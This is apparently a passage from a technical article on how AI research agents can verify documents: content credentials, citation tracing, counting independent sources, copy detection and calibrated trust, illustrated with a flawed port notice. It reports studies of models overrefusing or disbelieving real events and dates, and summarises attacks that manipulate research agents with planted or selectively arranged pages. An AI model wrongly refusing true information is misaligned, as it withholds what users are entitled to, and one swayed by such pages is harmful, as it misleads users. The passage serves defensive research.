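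They then checked the credential and the watermark together, classifying an image as contradictory if it had the watermark but its valid manifest did not disclose AI use. This combined check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The perfect score reflects favourable conditions, since they had added the watermarks themselves using a single, very robust method. If an attacker removed the watermark, only the misleading manifest would remain, with nothing to contradict it.

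Nemecek and colleagues say that the specification permits a signer to omit the AI origin. But C2PA's implementation guidance requires every standard manifest to state whether the software created the file or opened an existing one, and to give a source type when the creation process includes content. The misleading manifest recorded only an edit, so it may have broken that rule. The rule offers little protection, though, if validators accept manifests that ignore it.

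Like the two dates in the port notice, the image's credential and watermark conflict within a single file, so at least one must be false or incomplete. An agent can read the dates directly, but it needs two specialised programs to detect the conflict in the image.

### What agents can check in late 2026

Most of this work concerns images, audio and video, but research agents mainly read text. In January 2026, Young and colleagues wrote that C2PA could cover text only in formats that support metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents. Version 2.4 of the specification now also defines ways to put manifests in web pages, structured text and plain text, according to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

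The method for plain text hides the manifest in invisible characters. A January 2026 paper on the website of the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for digital text, argues that this breaks the Consortium's rules for those characters. The Consortium's technical committee also discussed whether the method was fragile or insecure, and recommended closer contact with C2PA. In research agents, software that cleans up a page before passing it to the model may delete the invisible characters, and the credential with them.

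An agent that can download files and run code can check hashes and signatures with standard software and look up archived pages with an ordinary web request. Developers can add credential checks with the Content Authenticity Initiative's Python library, which Nemecek and colleagues used to sign their images. An agent that receives only the extracted text of a page cannot run checks that need the original file.

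Some agent software uses hashes automatically, but to protect itself. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that recomputes the SHA-256 hash of each component it installs, such as a file of instructions for the agent, and stops if the hash is wrong. It also stamps its list of installed components using a secret key, but by default it derives the key from the list's location on the computer. Another program running under the same user account could read the key and forge the stamp. The system therefore catches accidental damage to the list but not this kind of deliberate attack. Neither check covers the web pages that an agent reads.

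Few official notices or news articles come with a hash, signature or credential, so the best available evidence of who published a page is often its web address. Over a secure (HTTPS) connection, the agent's software checks that it has reached a server authorised for that address and that nobody altered the page on the way. To check the port notice this way, the agent would need to get the Office of Port Statistics' real address from an independent source, such as a government directory. It would also have to fetch the notice from that address, because a copy on another site doesn't prove where the notice came from.

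## Following citations and counting independent sources

The port notice backs its finding with a reference to an article in the *Harbour Review*. An agent that searches for the port's failure rate could find both documents, and two documents that agree look like stronger evidence than one. Whether they are depends on where the article got its figure. The agent can find out by working through four questions:

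1. Does the cited work exist?
2. Does it say what the citing document claims it says?
3. What does it rest on: its own observations or records, or another source?
4. If several works support the claim, do their chains of references end in separate origins?

The agent repeats the first three questions for each new source. It stops when it reaches an original record, a dead end, or a document it has already visited. In the last case, the citation is circular.

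### How citations can create a false consensus

Specialists often skip these questions. In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the citations behind a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the muscles. Greenberg mapped 242 papers and the 675 citations between them, which formed more than 220,000 chains of support for the belief.

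Those chains led back to very few experiments. Four papers with original data, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and six others weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the citations to original data. Some authors stated the belief as fact and cited a paper that had only proposed it as a hypothesis, and others cited papers that said nothing about it. Nearly all of these references would pass the first question, because the papers exist, so finding the problems requires reading the papers and counting the laboratories.

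Wikipedia has produced circular citations. Eric Randall described one in the New Yorker's *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (2014). In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. The name later appeared in British newspapers and a university press book, and the Wikipedia article came to cite a 2010 *Telegraph* piece as evidence for it. A reader who checked that reference would have found a real newspaper article that made the same claim. Only the third question, about where the newspaper got the name, would have exposed the problem.

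A nickname is an odd case, since it becomes real once enough people use it. Repetition can't do the same for an inspection result.

### Whether the cited work exists and supports the claim

Research agents themselves sometimes cite pages that do not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses cited by these agents and by commercial language models are fabricated. It also mentions an evaluation of whether cited pages support the claims attached to them, which they did for 78 per cent of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94 per cent of those from Claude with search. Such scores are too high if the evaluators assume that every cited page exists.

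Law is a good test of whether agents can catch these errors, because US courts identify each decision by a volume and page number. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) assembled 1,300 short legal passages. Most came from real court briefs, and the researchers planted errors in half of those. Agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

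GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors when it worked as an agent, compared with 58.2 per cent without search, but only 40.8 per cent of the agent's flags were correct. Claude Code, a commercial agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8 per cent), but 76.1 per cent of its flags were correct.

Many of the false alarms involved cases missing from CourtListener. The test passages contained 132 correct citations to such cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 per cent of them as fabricated, apparently treating absence from one database as proof. GPT-5 flagged 25.0 per cent, confirmed 40 of the citations through other searches, and left 33 undecided.

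A missing entry is weaker evidence of fabrication when the database is less complete. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations are fabricated and that the database contains 90 per cent of the real ones. It will lack all 50 fabricated citations and 95 of the 950 real ones, so a missing citation is almost twice as likely to be real as fabricated. The agent should try a second database, preferably one with different gaps. Repeating the search in the same database doesn't help, but GPT-5 looked up the same citation more than once in 39.7 per cent of passages. It also reached its limit of 30 steps in 29.5 per cent of passages, sometimes before it had checked every citation.

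A reference can also lead to the wrong work. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. One draft cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" with a volume and page number that belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* An agent that checked only whether the volume and page number led to a real case would have accepted the citation, so agents also need to compare the title, author and date.

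Answering the second question requires the text of the cited work. The *Cureus* article's reference to the bixonimania preprint would have passed an existence check, but reading the preprint would have exposed the hoax. In the legal test, GPT-5 found 95.2 per cent of altered quotations and 83.2 per cent of misstated rulings, but only 52.8 per cent of wrong page references. It often could not check the page numbers because free copies of many opinions omit them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

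### Tracing the port notice

Suppose the agent finds the *Harbour Review* article, which reports, as the notice claims, that 37 of 412 containers, or 11 per cent, failed inspection. The article's only source is the notice, so the agent still hasn't found an inspection log, a named inspector or any other original record.

The circle also raises a question about timing, because the article used the notice and the notice cites the article, yet neither could have drawn on the other before it existed. Either the office added the reference to the notice later, or one publisher saw the other's draft. An archived copy of the notice without the reference would favour the first explanation. It would also show that the office had changed the notice without changing the date in its heading, which matters for the June inspections too.

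The agent could have detected the copying from the wrong percentage even if the article had not named its source. Langlois and Seignobos gave historians the rule that copies with the same mistakes in the same places come from one another or from a common ancestor. Anyone who calculated the rate from 37 and 412 would get 9.0 per cent, so two documents that both give 11 per cent beside those counts almost certainly share a source, however differently they are worded. Agreement on a correct figure would be much weaker evidence of copying, since separate observers of the same inspections should get the same counts.

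Finding the inspection log would let the agent check whether the office had copied and calculated correctly. But if the office took its figures from the log, the two count as one source. For independent support, the agent would need something like the shipping companies' own records of which containers failed.

### What makes two sources independent

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give a formal rule. They represent the history of claims as a graph, with an arrow from each source to whatever relies on it. A root is a source with nothing behind it in the graph, such as a sensor log or an imported document. For a claim *u*, let *R*(*u*) be the set of roots that *u* descends from and that the agent's policy accepts. Two claims *u* and *v* are independent only if

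*R*(*u*) ≠ ∅, *R*(*v*) ≠ ∅ and *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) = ∅.

Two claims count as independent only if each has at least one acceptable root and they have no acceptable roots in common. Without the first condition, two rumours with no known origin would count as independent, because they share no roots.

The port documents fail this test either way. Each version of a document gets its own entry in the graph, so the graph has no loops, and the notice and the article both descend from the earliest version of the notice. If the agent accepts that version as a root, the notice and the article share it, but if the agent rejects it because no inspection records support it, both sets of roots are empty.

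The rule is deliberately strict. Suppose one article uses the notice and an interview with an inspector, while another uses the notice and the shipping companies' records. Because the articles share a root, they don't count as independent under the rule, even though each has evidence the other lacks. An agent can recover some of that evidence by tracing each statement in an article separately.

He and Yu designed the rule for an agent's stored memories, where several summaries of the same claim can seem to confirm each other. They tested their wider system on 24 hand-written cases. It blocked all 19 unsupported statements and kept all five supported ones, while a simpler method that only labelled each statement with its source let 18 of the 19 through. Their test software did not trace full graphs, so the result is weak evidence of how well an agent could apply the rule to web pages.

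*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) applies the same idea in a scoring guide for search agents. The guide has a language model identify where each cited source's support "ultimately" comes from and group the sources by that origin. Reposts, paraphrases and articles built on the same press release go into one group. Separate interviews, measurements or datasets go into different groups, even if they concern the same event. The sources count as corroborating each other only if there are at least two groups.

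Deciding where to stop tracing is difficult. If two reporters separately interview the same mistaken official, the scoring guide could treat their reports as independent because the reporters worked separately. A graph that went back one step further would show the official as the source of both reports. Their independence depends on whether a mistake behind one report would also have affected the other.

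An agent's own searches can make its sources dependent on each other. If it searches for a term coined on one website, most of the results will come from that website or from people who read it. Agents base new searches on what they have already read, and Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Security of Deep Research Agents*. They planted pages that described an invented measure for comparing products or other options but contained no instructions to the agent. In 3,520 runs on an offline copy of search results, these pages made the attacker's choice the top recommendation in 16 to 28 per cent of reports. Tracking where material came from helped, but an attacker could get around this defence by spreading the pages over several sites.

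### How much three reports are worth

Probability theory shows how much copying matters. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. When a new report arrives, the odds change by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(report appears | claim is true) / P(report appears | claim is false).

Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent, and each original report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three.

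| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Final odds | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 | 0.25 | 20 |
| One report | 3 | 0.75 | 43 |
| Three copies of one report | 3 | 0.75 | 43 |
| Two independent reports and a copy of one | 9 | 2.25 | 69 |
| Three independent reports | 27 | 6.75 | 87 |

A newspaper that reprints every story without checking is as likely to print a false story as a true one, so the likelihood ratio of a reprint, given the original report, is 1, and the copies add no evidence. An agent that mistook three copies for independent reports would put the probability at 87 per cent instead of 43. With ten copies it would put the probability at 99.99 per cent, although the correct figure would still be 43.

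Some newspapers check what they reprint. If an editor would print 90 per cent of true stories and 60 per cent of false ones, the reprint has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. An original report with a ratio of 3 and two such reprints, each checked separately, multiply the odds by 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75, which gives a probability of 63 per cent. A strict rule that counts reports with a shared root as one source would ignore this extra support, but an agent can rarely tell how carefully an editor checked.

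The strength of the evidence from each origin also matters. One inspection log that was 50 times as likely to exist in its present form if the claim were true as if it were false would raise the probability to 93 per cent, more than the three independent reports do together.

### How language models treat copies

Copies are common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text. They linked 18.9 per cent of the articles to a copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28 per cent of the full collection and lacked the matching articles for many copies. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner, and 22 were other licensed material. Another 27 were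 false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages. Removing the boilerplate eliminated most of these errors and left the overall share at 18.9 per cent.

The researchers then tested whether four language models treated copies of a report as independent confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to rely on, and attributed the reports to invented news outlets. The table shows how often each model judged the claims true. In one condition, the researchers included a note saying that all the reports were reprints of the same story and counted as one source.

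| Model | One report (%) | Three identical copies (%) | Three copies with the note (%) | Three differently worded reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

A model that counted sources correctly would accept a claim as often after three copies of a report as after one. The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted claims far more often after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after a single report, so its rate had little room to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64 to 76 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. But when the models could also answer "unsure", Pro accepted 11 per cent of the claims after one report, 59 per cent after three copies and 100 per cent after three differently worded reports.

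Different outlet names caused part of the effect. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 per cent.

No model counted sources correctly when given the note. The note had little effect on the small models. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, down from 76 per cent and well below the 64 per cent it accepted after one report without a note. It also rejected every true claim about invented people that carried the note, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story. When "unsure" was an option, it gave that answer every time, which is more reasonable when there is only one unverified source. All four models are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may handle the note better.

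Exact repetition has limits as a way to persuade models. The small models accepted fewer claims with ten identical copies than with three (44 per cent for Llama 3.2 and 50 per cent for phi4). In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied 12 models over more than ten million trials, mostly by proposing answers to problems the models were solving. They found that repeated pieces of evidence together moved a model less than the sum of their separate effects, and that models discounted exact repetitions much more than other repeated evidence.

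This discount helps against verbatim reprints, but an attacker can have a language model reword each copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's jump from 76 to 100 per cent for differently worded reports shows how easily rewording gets around the discount. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) reports that the agents in another test, DeepHalluBench, tended to favour evidence they met early or repeatedly. The two results are compatible because the pages that agents find are rarely word-for-word identical.

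Kawada and Kellis also found that models gave too little weight to their own initial view. They describe a model's final judgement of a proposed answer, compared with an alternative, as

log(final odds) = *w* × log(initial odds) + effect of the evidence.

Correct updating requires *w* = 1, but in the arithmetic tests *w* ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. As a rough illustration, a model with *w* = 0.4 that began with odds of 1 to 4 would behave as if they were about 0.57 to 1. A report that tripled the odds would then raise the model's probability to 63 per cent instead of 43, so it would be too confident after the first report, before it had seen any copies.

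Asking a model whether two sources are independent may not stop it from treating copies as separate evidence. On some logic problems, models adopted a wrong answer 93 to 100 per cent of the time when someone proposed it during the task, even though they had rejected that answer when asked to check it. Similarly, a model might recognise that two articles are copies and still become more confident after reading both.

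Research agents that run their own searches also mistake copies of a claim for independent evidence. Ruihua Zhou and colleagues showed this in *Evidence Laundering*, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2026. According to *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026), the agents in that experiment treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. A filter that merged pages with the same underlying structure, or "writing skeleton", reduced the effect.

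Running several agents doesn't create independent evidence if they all read the same pages. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, arranged true statements into social media feeds that hinted at a rumour without establishing it. One feed placed a police officer at the start of the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. All five agents that read it concluded that he was the first victim. Across 1,090 rumours, acceptance stayed above 50 per cent both after a majority vote among five agents and after another model reviewed their reports and the feed. By He and Yu's rule, the five reports count as one source because they all come from the same feed.

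### Removing copies before the model reads them

Since models count sources badly, software can group copies first and show the model one document from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulated news stream in which a model decided which claims were true. Each false claim arrived as one original and ten verbatim copies. The software's detection rate was 92 per cent, the same as they had measured on lightly edited reprints.

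| Model | False claims accepted, all reports (%) | False claims accepted, one per group (%) | True claims accepted, all reports (%) | True claims accepted, one per group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56 | 35 | 28 | 24 |
| phi4 | 57 | 33 | 51 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 65 | 85 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 47 | 69 | 67 |

Grouping reduced the share of true claims accepted by at most about four percentage points. A fixed rule that accepted any claim with two apparent sources did much worse. It rejected half of the true claims, because half had only one source, and still accepted 57 per cent of the false ones. The software missed each copy with probability 0.08, so the chance that it missed at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent. Any copy it missed looked like a second source, so an attacker benefits from publishing more copies under this rule.

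Matching text fails once someone rewords the copies. The software compared runs of five consecutive words. When phi4 rewrote 200 articles, the software linked none of them to their originals, and it did no better with rewrites by Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the simulation, grouping therefore did not change how many reworded false claims the models accepted.

A rewrite usually keeps the names and numbers, however. The researchers' alternative measures how many of these are new in the later article. If *E*(*o*) is the set of names, dates, figures and quotations in the earlier article and *E*(*r*) the set in the later one, then

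novelty = |*E*(*r*) \ *E*(*o*)| / |*E*(*r*)|,

where *E*(*r*) \ *E*(*o*) contains the items found only in the later article. They treated a novelty below 0.4 as a sign of copying. If the *Harbour Review* article contained ten such items and seven also appeared in the notice, its novelty would be 0.3, and the software would group the two.

This test caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 added invented details to make a rewrite look original, the test still caught 74 per cent. In ordinary journalism, it caught only 17 per cent of the pairs in which reporters had worked from the same source, such as an agency story or press release, because reporters usually add names and figures of their own. It would count the articles in the remaining pairs as separate sources.

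The researchers also ran both detectors on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Without grouping, phi4 accepted 57 to 67 per cent of the false claims, depending on the type of copy. With grouping, it accepted 9 per cent of those spread by verbatim copies, 14 per cent of those in rewrites, and 34 per cent of those in rewrites with invented details. Its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved by similar amounts on false claims, but its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 10 points, a large loss if a user needs the information.

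Filters also fall short when an agent does its own searching, because they work only on pages it has already retrieved. If copies push the inspection log out of the top search results, removing the copies doesn't retrieve the log. Yang and colleagues therefore train agents to keep searching past the copies until they reach the primary source.

An agent that can open pages can also follow credits such as "according to the Office of Port Statistics", which neither detector uses. These credits identify an article's source even if the journalist has changed every sentence and added new names. Following them would catch many of the press-release stories that the novelty test misses, but not those that omit the credit.

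None of these methods catches two publishers who agree in advance to make the same false claim but write their articles separately. The articles share no text, neither credits the other, and each appears to have its own origin. In the simulation, grouping had no effect on such claims. The agent would have to ask the third question again about each article and look for records that its publisher did not write.

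## Deciding how much to trust a flawed document and what to report

An agent that has found the port notice's errors and traced its only reference back to the notice itself still has to answer the user. It could repeat the 11 per cent figure, ignore the notice, or do something in between. The right choice depends on how likely the figures are to be correct despite the errors, and on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

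### What one flaw does to confidence

The odds calculation for counting sources also works for flaws. If a reliable document is one whose main finding is correct, then

odds after finding the flaw = odds before × P(flaw | reliable) / P(flaw | unreliable).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a document starts with odds of 9 to 1 of being reliable, a probability of 90 per cent. A wrong weekday appears in 2 per cent of reliable documents and 6 per cent of unreliable ones. Finding one multiplies the odds by 2/6, so they fall to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, and the document is still probably reliable. A correct weekday would have raised the odds only to about 9.4 to 1, because 98 per cent of reliable documents and 94 per cent of unreliable ones get the weekday right.

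Common flaws, such as the inconsistencies that statcheck found in psychology papers, are weaker evidence that a paper is unreliable. If nine in ten papers were reliable and half of all papers had such a flaw, at least 44 per cent of the reliable ones would have it. The odds that a paper with the flaw was reliable would then be at least 4 to 1, even if every unreliable paper had it.

An agent will rarely know these rates, but it can roughly estimate the size of the change by asking how often an honest, competent office would make the same mistake.

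### Several flaws from one cause

The port notice also describes inspections that took place after the date in its heading. Suppose that this flaw appears in 1 per cent of reliable documents and 5 per cent of unreliable ones. Multiplying the odds again, this time by 1/5, would lower them from 3:1 to 0.6:1, and the probability that the notice is reliable to 38 per cent.

That calculation is valid only if the two flaws occur independently among reliable documents and among unreliable ones. In the notice, a clerk who forgot to update the month may have caused both. The agent therefore needs to know how often documents with the first flaw also have the second. Suppose the second flaw appears in 40 per cent of reliable documents with a wrong weekday and 50 per cent of unreliable ones. It then multiplies the odds that the document is reliable by only 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, leaving them at 2.4 to 1, a probability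 of 71 per cent. Treating the flaws as independent would have made a document that is probably reliable look probably unreliable.

### Which statement a flaw affects

The calculation so far has treated the document as a whole, but a flaw can matter a lot for one statement and hardly at all for another. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that the notice's two counts, 37 failures and 412 containers, are correct.

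| Flaw | How often it appears if the counts are right (%) | How often it appears if they are wrong (%) | Odds that the counts are right, given this flaw alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the wrong length | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Percentage that does not match the counts | 2 | 20 | 0.9 to 1 |

These rates are also invented, but they differ because a mistyped count would directly cause a mismatch with the percentage, while the short hash is evidence only of general carelessness. Whatever removed two characters from the hash probably did not affect the inspection figures. The 11 per cent figure is in even more doubt than the counts, because it can't be correct if both counts are correct and all three numbers refer to the same containers.

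### How models weigh sources

Language models make little use of a source's reliability when they revise an answer. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. They then told each model that a named news site had given a particular figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was either correct or off by a factor of two or three. The 132 news sites varied in reliability and popularity.

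Across nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change in the model's answer had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The size of a change depends partly on the scale of the numbers in the question, so comparing sites on the same question is more informative. In those comparisons, the models made the larger change for the more reliable site in 51 to 52 per cent of pairs, when chance would give 50.

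Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true figures and resisting false ones, but no better at considering the source. GPT-5, the newest model tested, kept 92 per cent of its correct answers when shown a wrong figure, but its correlation with source reliability was 0.03.

Part of the problem is that models don't act on what they know. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before answering, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with established reliability scores. The changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the established scores, so asking for a rating first helped a little. Zhu and colleagues' agents were more sensitive to the publisher, but their publishers differed more in authority than most news sites do.

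A related experiment suggests that a model should judge the publisher before it reads the page. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) had five small open models rank websites by authority, measured by PageRank, a score based on how many important pages link to a site. Qwen3-32B's best ranking from web addresses alone had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank. Adding text from each page usually made rankings worse. When Qwen3-8B scored a whole list of sites at once, adding text lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.29. Text did help with pairs of sites that had similar PageRank scores, where the address alone gives little information.

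Yao and colleagues also gave the models 120 yes/no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages of mixed authority. They compared several ways of choosing which pages a model read before answering. The table gives averages calculated from the five models' results.

| Pages the model read | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No filter | 55.0 |
| Three most relevant | 50.3 |
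| Three most useful for answering | 57.8 |
| Three most authoritative, judged by address alone | 69.7 |

The gain is large, but the researchers chose topics prone to misinformation and mixed strong and weak sites, and both choices favor this kind of filter. PageRank also measures prominence rather than accuracy. Yao and colleagues note that some official sites score low because few pages link to them, so a filter could discard a small port authority's genuine records, and it would also keep a wrong percentage published on a famous institution's site.

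How a claim reaches the model might also affect whether the model adopts it. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code assigned to an item and allowed it to abstain. When a tool result contained a false code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. When the false code appeared instead as the model's own earlier statement, the model never gave it.

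A further test weakened the apparent explanation that the model was deferring to tools. Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text beside it, and varied which one named the item. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the code was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. Being told to consult a record may therefore matter more than where the record appears. Adopting the code was also fairly reasonable, since nothing in the conversation contradicted it.

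Adding an "unchecked" label and nine other fields to the tool result did not clearly help. The model accepted the record's code, true or false, in 18 of 36 trials with the label and 25 of 36 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The model could not tell true codes from false ones, so the label could only have made it more cautious about both. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that looked up the correct code. The model used it in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time.

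### Too much distrust

An agent that rejected every document would be useless, even though it would never adopt a falsehood. The aim is calibrated trust, where the agent's confidence in a source matches how often such sources are right. If 75 per cent of one kind of document are right, an agent that puts the chance at 50 per cent is as far off as one that puts it at 100.

Recent events often cause excessive distrust. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, discusses a test that the magazine *Wired* ran hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". Perplexity replied that the claim was "not supported by credible reporting" and suggested that the user had seen misinformation.

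*Wired* attributed the errors to training data that ended before the event. The Tow Center disagreed, because ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly two days after the raid, too soon for anyone to have retrained it. ChatGPT more likely failed to search the first time. Perplexity's spokesman told *Wired* that its system erred because it had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it.

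Some models have rejected the correct date. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, it disputed that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model accused him of trickery while it was offline, but accepted the date once it could search.

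Searching doesn't always remove the doubt. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's account from February 2026, quotes the written reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro as it read real news stories. The model described them as "alternate reality or satire" and suspected that someone was testing it, although its instructions gave the current date. It still reached a reasonable answer nearly every time. One user's examples don't show how common the problem was.

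Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studied the cause using 800 requests to summarise documents from 2026. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, varying which model had written the example answers. The trained model still doubted the date when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from two other companies' models.

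The doubt came mostly from about 700 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts removed the doubt, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Developers may therefore need to show a model how to accept a surprising date as well as remove the bad examples.

The odds formula shows why unfamiliarity is poor evidence against a recent report. A model whose training data ended in 2024 has no memory of any event in 2026, whether real or invented. The probability that it doesn't recognise the event is close to 1 in both cases, so their ratio is close to 1 and the odds should hardly change.

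Teaching a model about deception can also make it distrust true claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models rated the believability of true and false claims, on a scale from 1 to 7, about events that happened after their training. When the researchers briefed Gemini 2.5 Flash on common persuasion tactics, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. The gap between the two ratings shrank from 0.88 points to 0.44. When the researchers added a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false, the gap grew to 1.96 points.

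The other model in the experiment, GPT-4o-mini, got better at telling true claims from false ones even without the reminder, so the side effect depends on the model. But an agent given a long list of warning signs should probably also be told that honest documents contain errors.

Mistaken checks also cause false alarms. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that classified a genuine video as fake, partly on the grounds that 29 February 2024 did not exist. One line of code would have shown that 2024 was a leap year. The same model classified a real construction accident as fake on the grounds that the injury was too improbable.

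### What the agent can do with the claim

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the claim | The flaw can't plausibly affect it | The user doesn't learn about the flaw |
| Use the claim and state the flaw | The claim is still useful, and the user can judge the risk | The user may remember the figure and forget the warning |
| Seek the original record | It may settle which statement is wrong | It takes time, and the record may not be public |
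| Set the document aside | Better evidence answers the question | Any true information found only in the document is lost |
| Abstain | The evidence doesn't settle the question, and a wrong answer could do harm | The user may have been able to use a partial answer |

Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence does not settle the question. The stakes help determine when it is better than an answer. If a correct claim brings the user a benefit *b* and a false one does harm *c*, stating the claim without a warning is better than leaving it out only when

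odds that the claim is right > *c*/*b*.

At odds of 3 to 1 in its favor, a claim is worth stating if the harm from being wrong is less than three times the benefit of being right. Those odds might be acceptable for a passing remark about the port but not for a decision to close it. Adding a warning changes this comparison because it reduces the harm if the claim is wrong.

Looking for the original is usually the best next step when a search takes little effort and the flaw affects the answer. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds a version of this rule into a research agent. A model rates each page's relevance and credibility separately. If a page is relevant but not credible, the agent looks for an authoritative source to check it against. If the agent can't open a page, it tries another kind of source.

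Models differ greatly in how readily they refuse to answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested what models remembered about news events. On questions about events after a model's training data appeared to end, refusal rates ranged from 13 per cent for Gemma 3 4B to 99 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Refusing is sensible for a model that can only use its memory, but an agent with a search tool should search first.

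For the port notice, the agent should first look for the inspection log. If it can't find the log or any other independent record, it can report the figures and their flaws, but it should not give a single failure rate, because it doesn't know whether the counts or the percentage is wrong.

### How a caveat gets lost

An agent may make the right decision about a document and still fail to tell the user about the flaw. Suppose it writes in its notes, "11 per cent failed, but 37 of 412 is 9.0 per cent." To save space, another model shortens this to "11 per cent failed (Office of Port Statistics)". The model that writes the report receives only the shorter note, which doesn't mention the discrepancy. Even if a caveat had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each handover, it would survive four handovers only 66 per cent of the time.

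*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from the AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The system planned to test several settings in one experiment. After later changes to the code, it effectively tested only one, but its paper still described all of them. Rasheed and colleagues attribute such failures to keeping requirements only as text in the model's input, where the model may overlook them as the text grows. A second model that reviews the draft may also miss the error, because it often works from the same incomplete material.

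Storing notes for later can make the problem worse. Bronder describes a hypothetical agent that guesses which plan a customer has and saves the guess. Days later, the agent searches its memory and finds the note with a record number and a timestamp, which make the guess look like the result of a lookup even though nobody has checked it.

### Linking each statement to its evidence

A claim-level record is meant to prevent this by keeping each statement attached to its evidence, including the evidence against it. For the port notice, it might contain:

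```
statement:       11 per cent of containers failed inspection
evidence:        the percentage printed in the port notice
contradictions:  37 / 412 = 9.0 per cent (same notice)
                 inspections completed in June 2025, heading dated March
same origin:     Harbour Review article (its only source is the notice)
not found:       inspection log
status:          disputed
```

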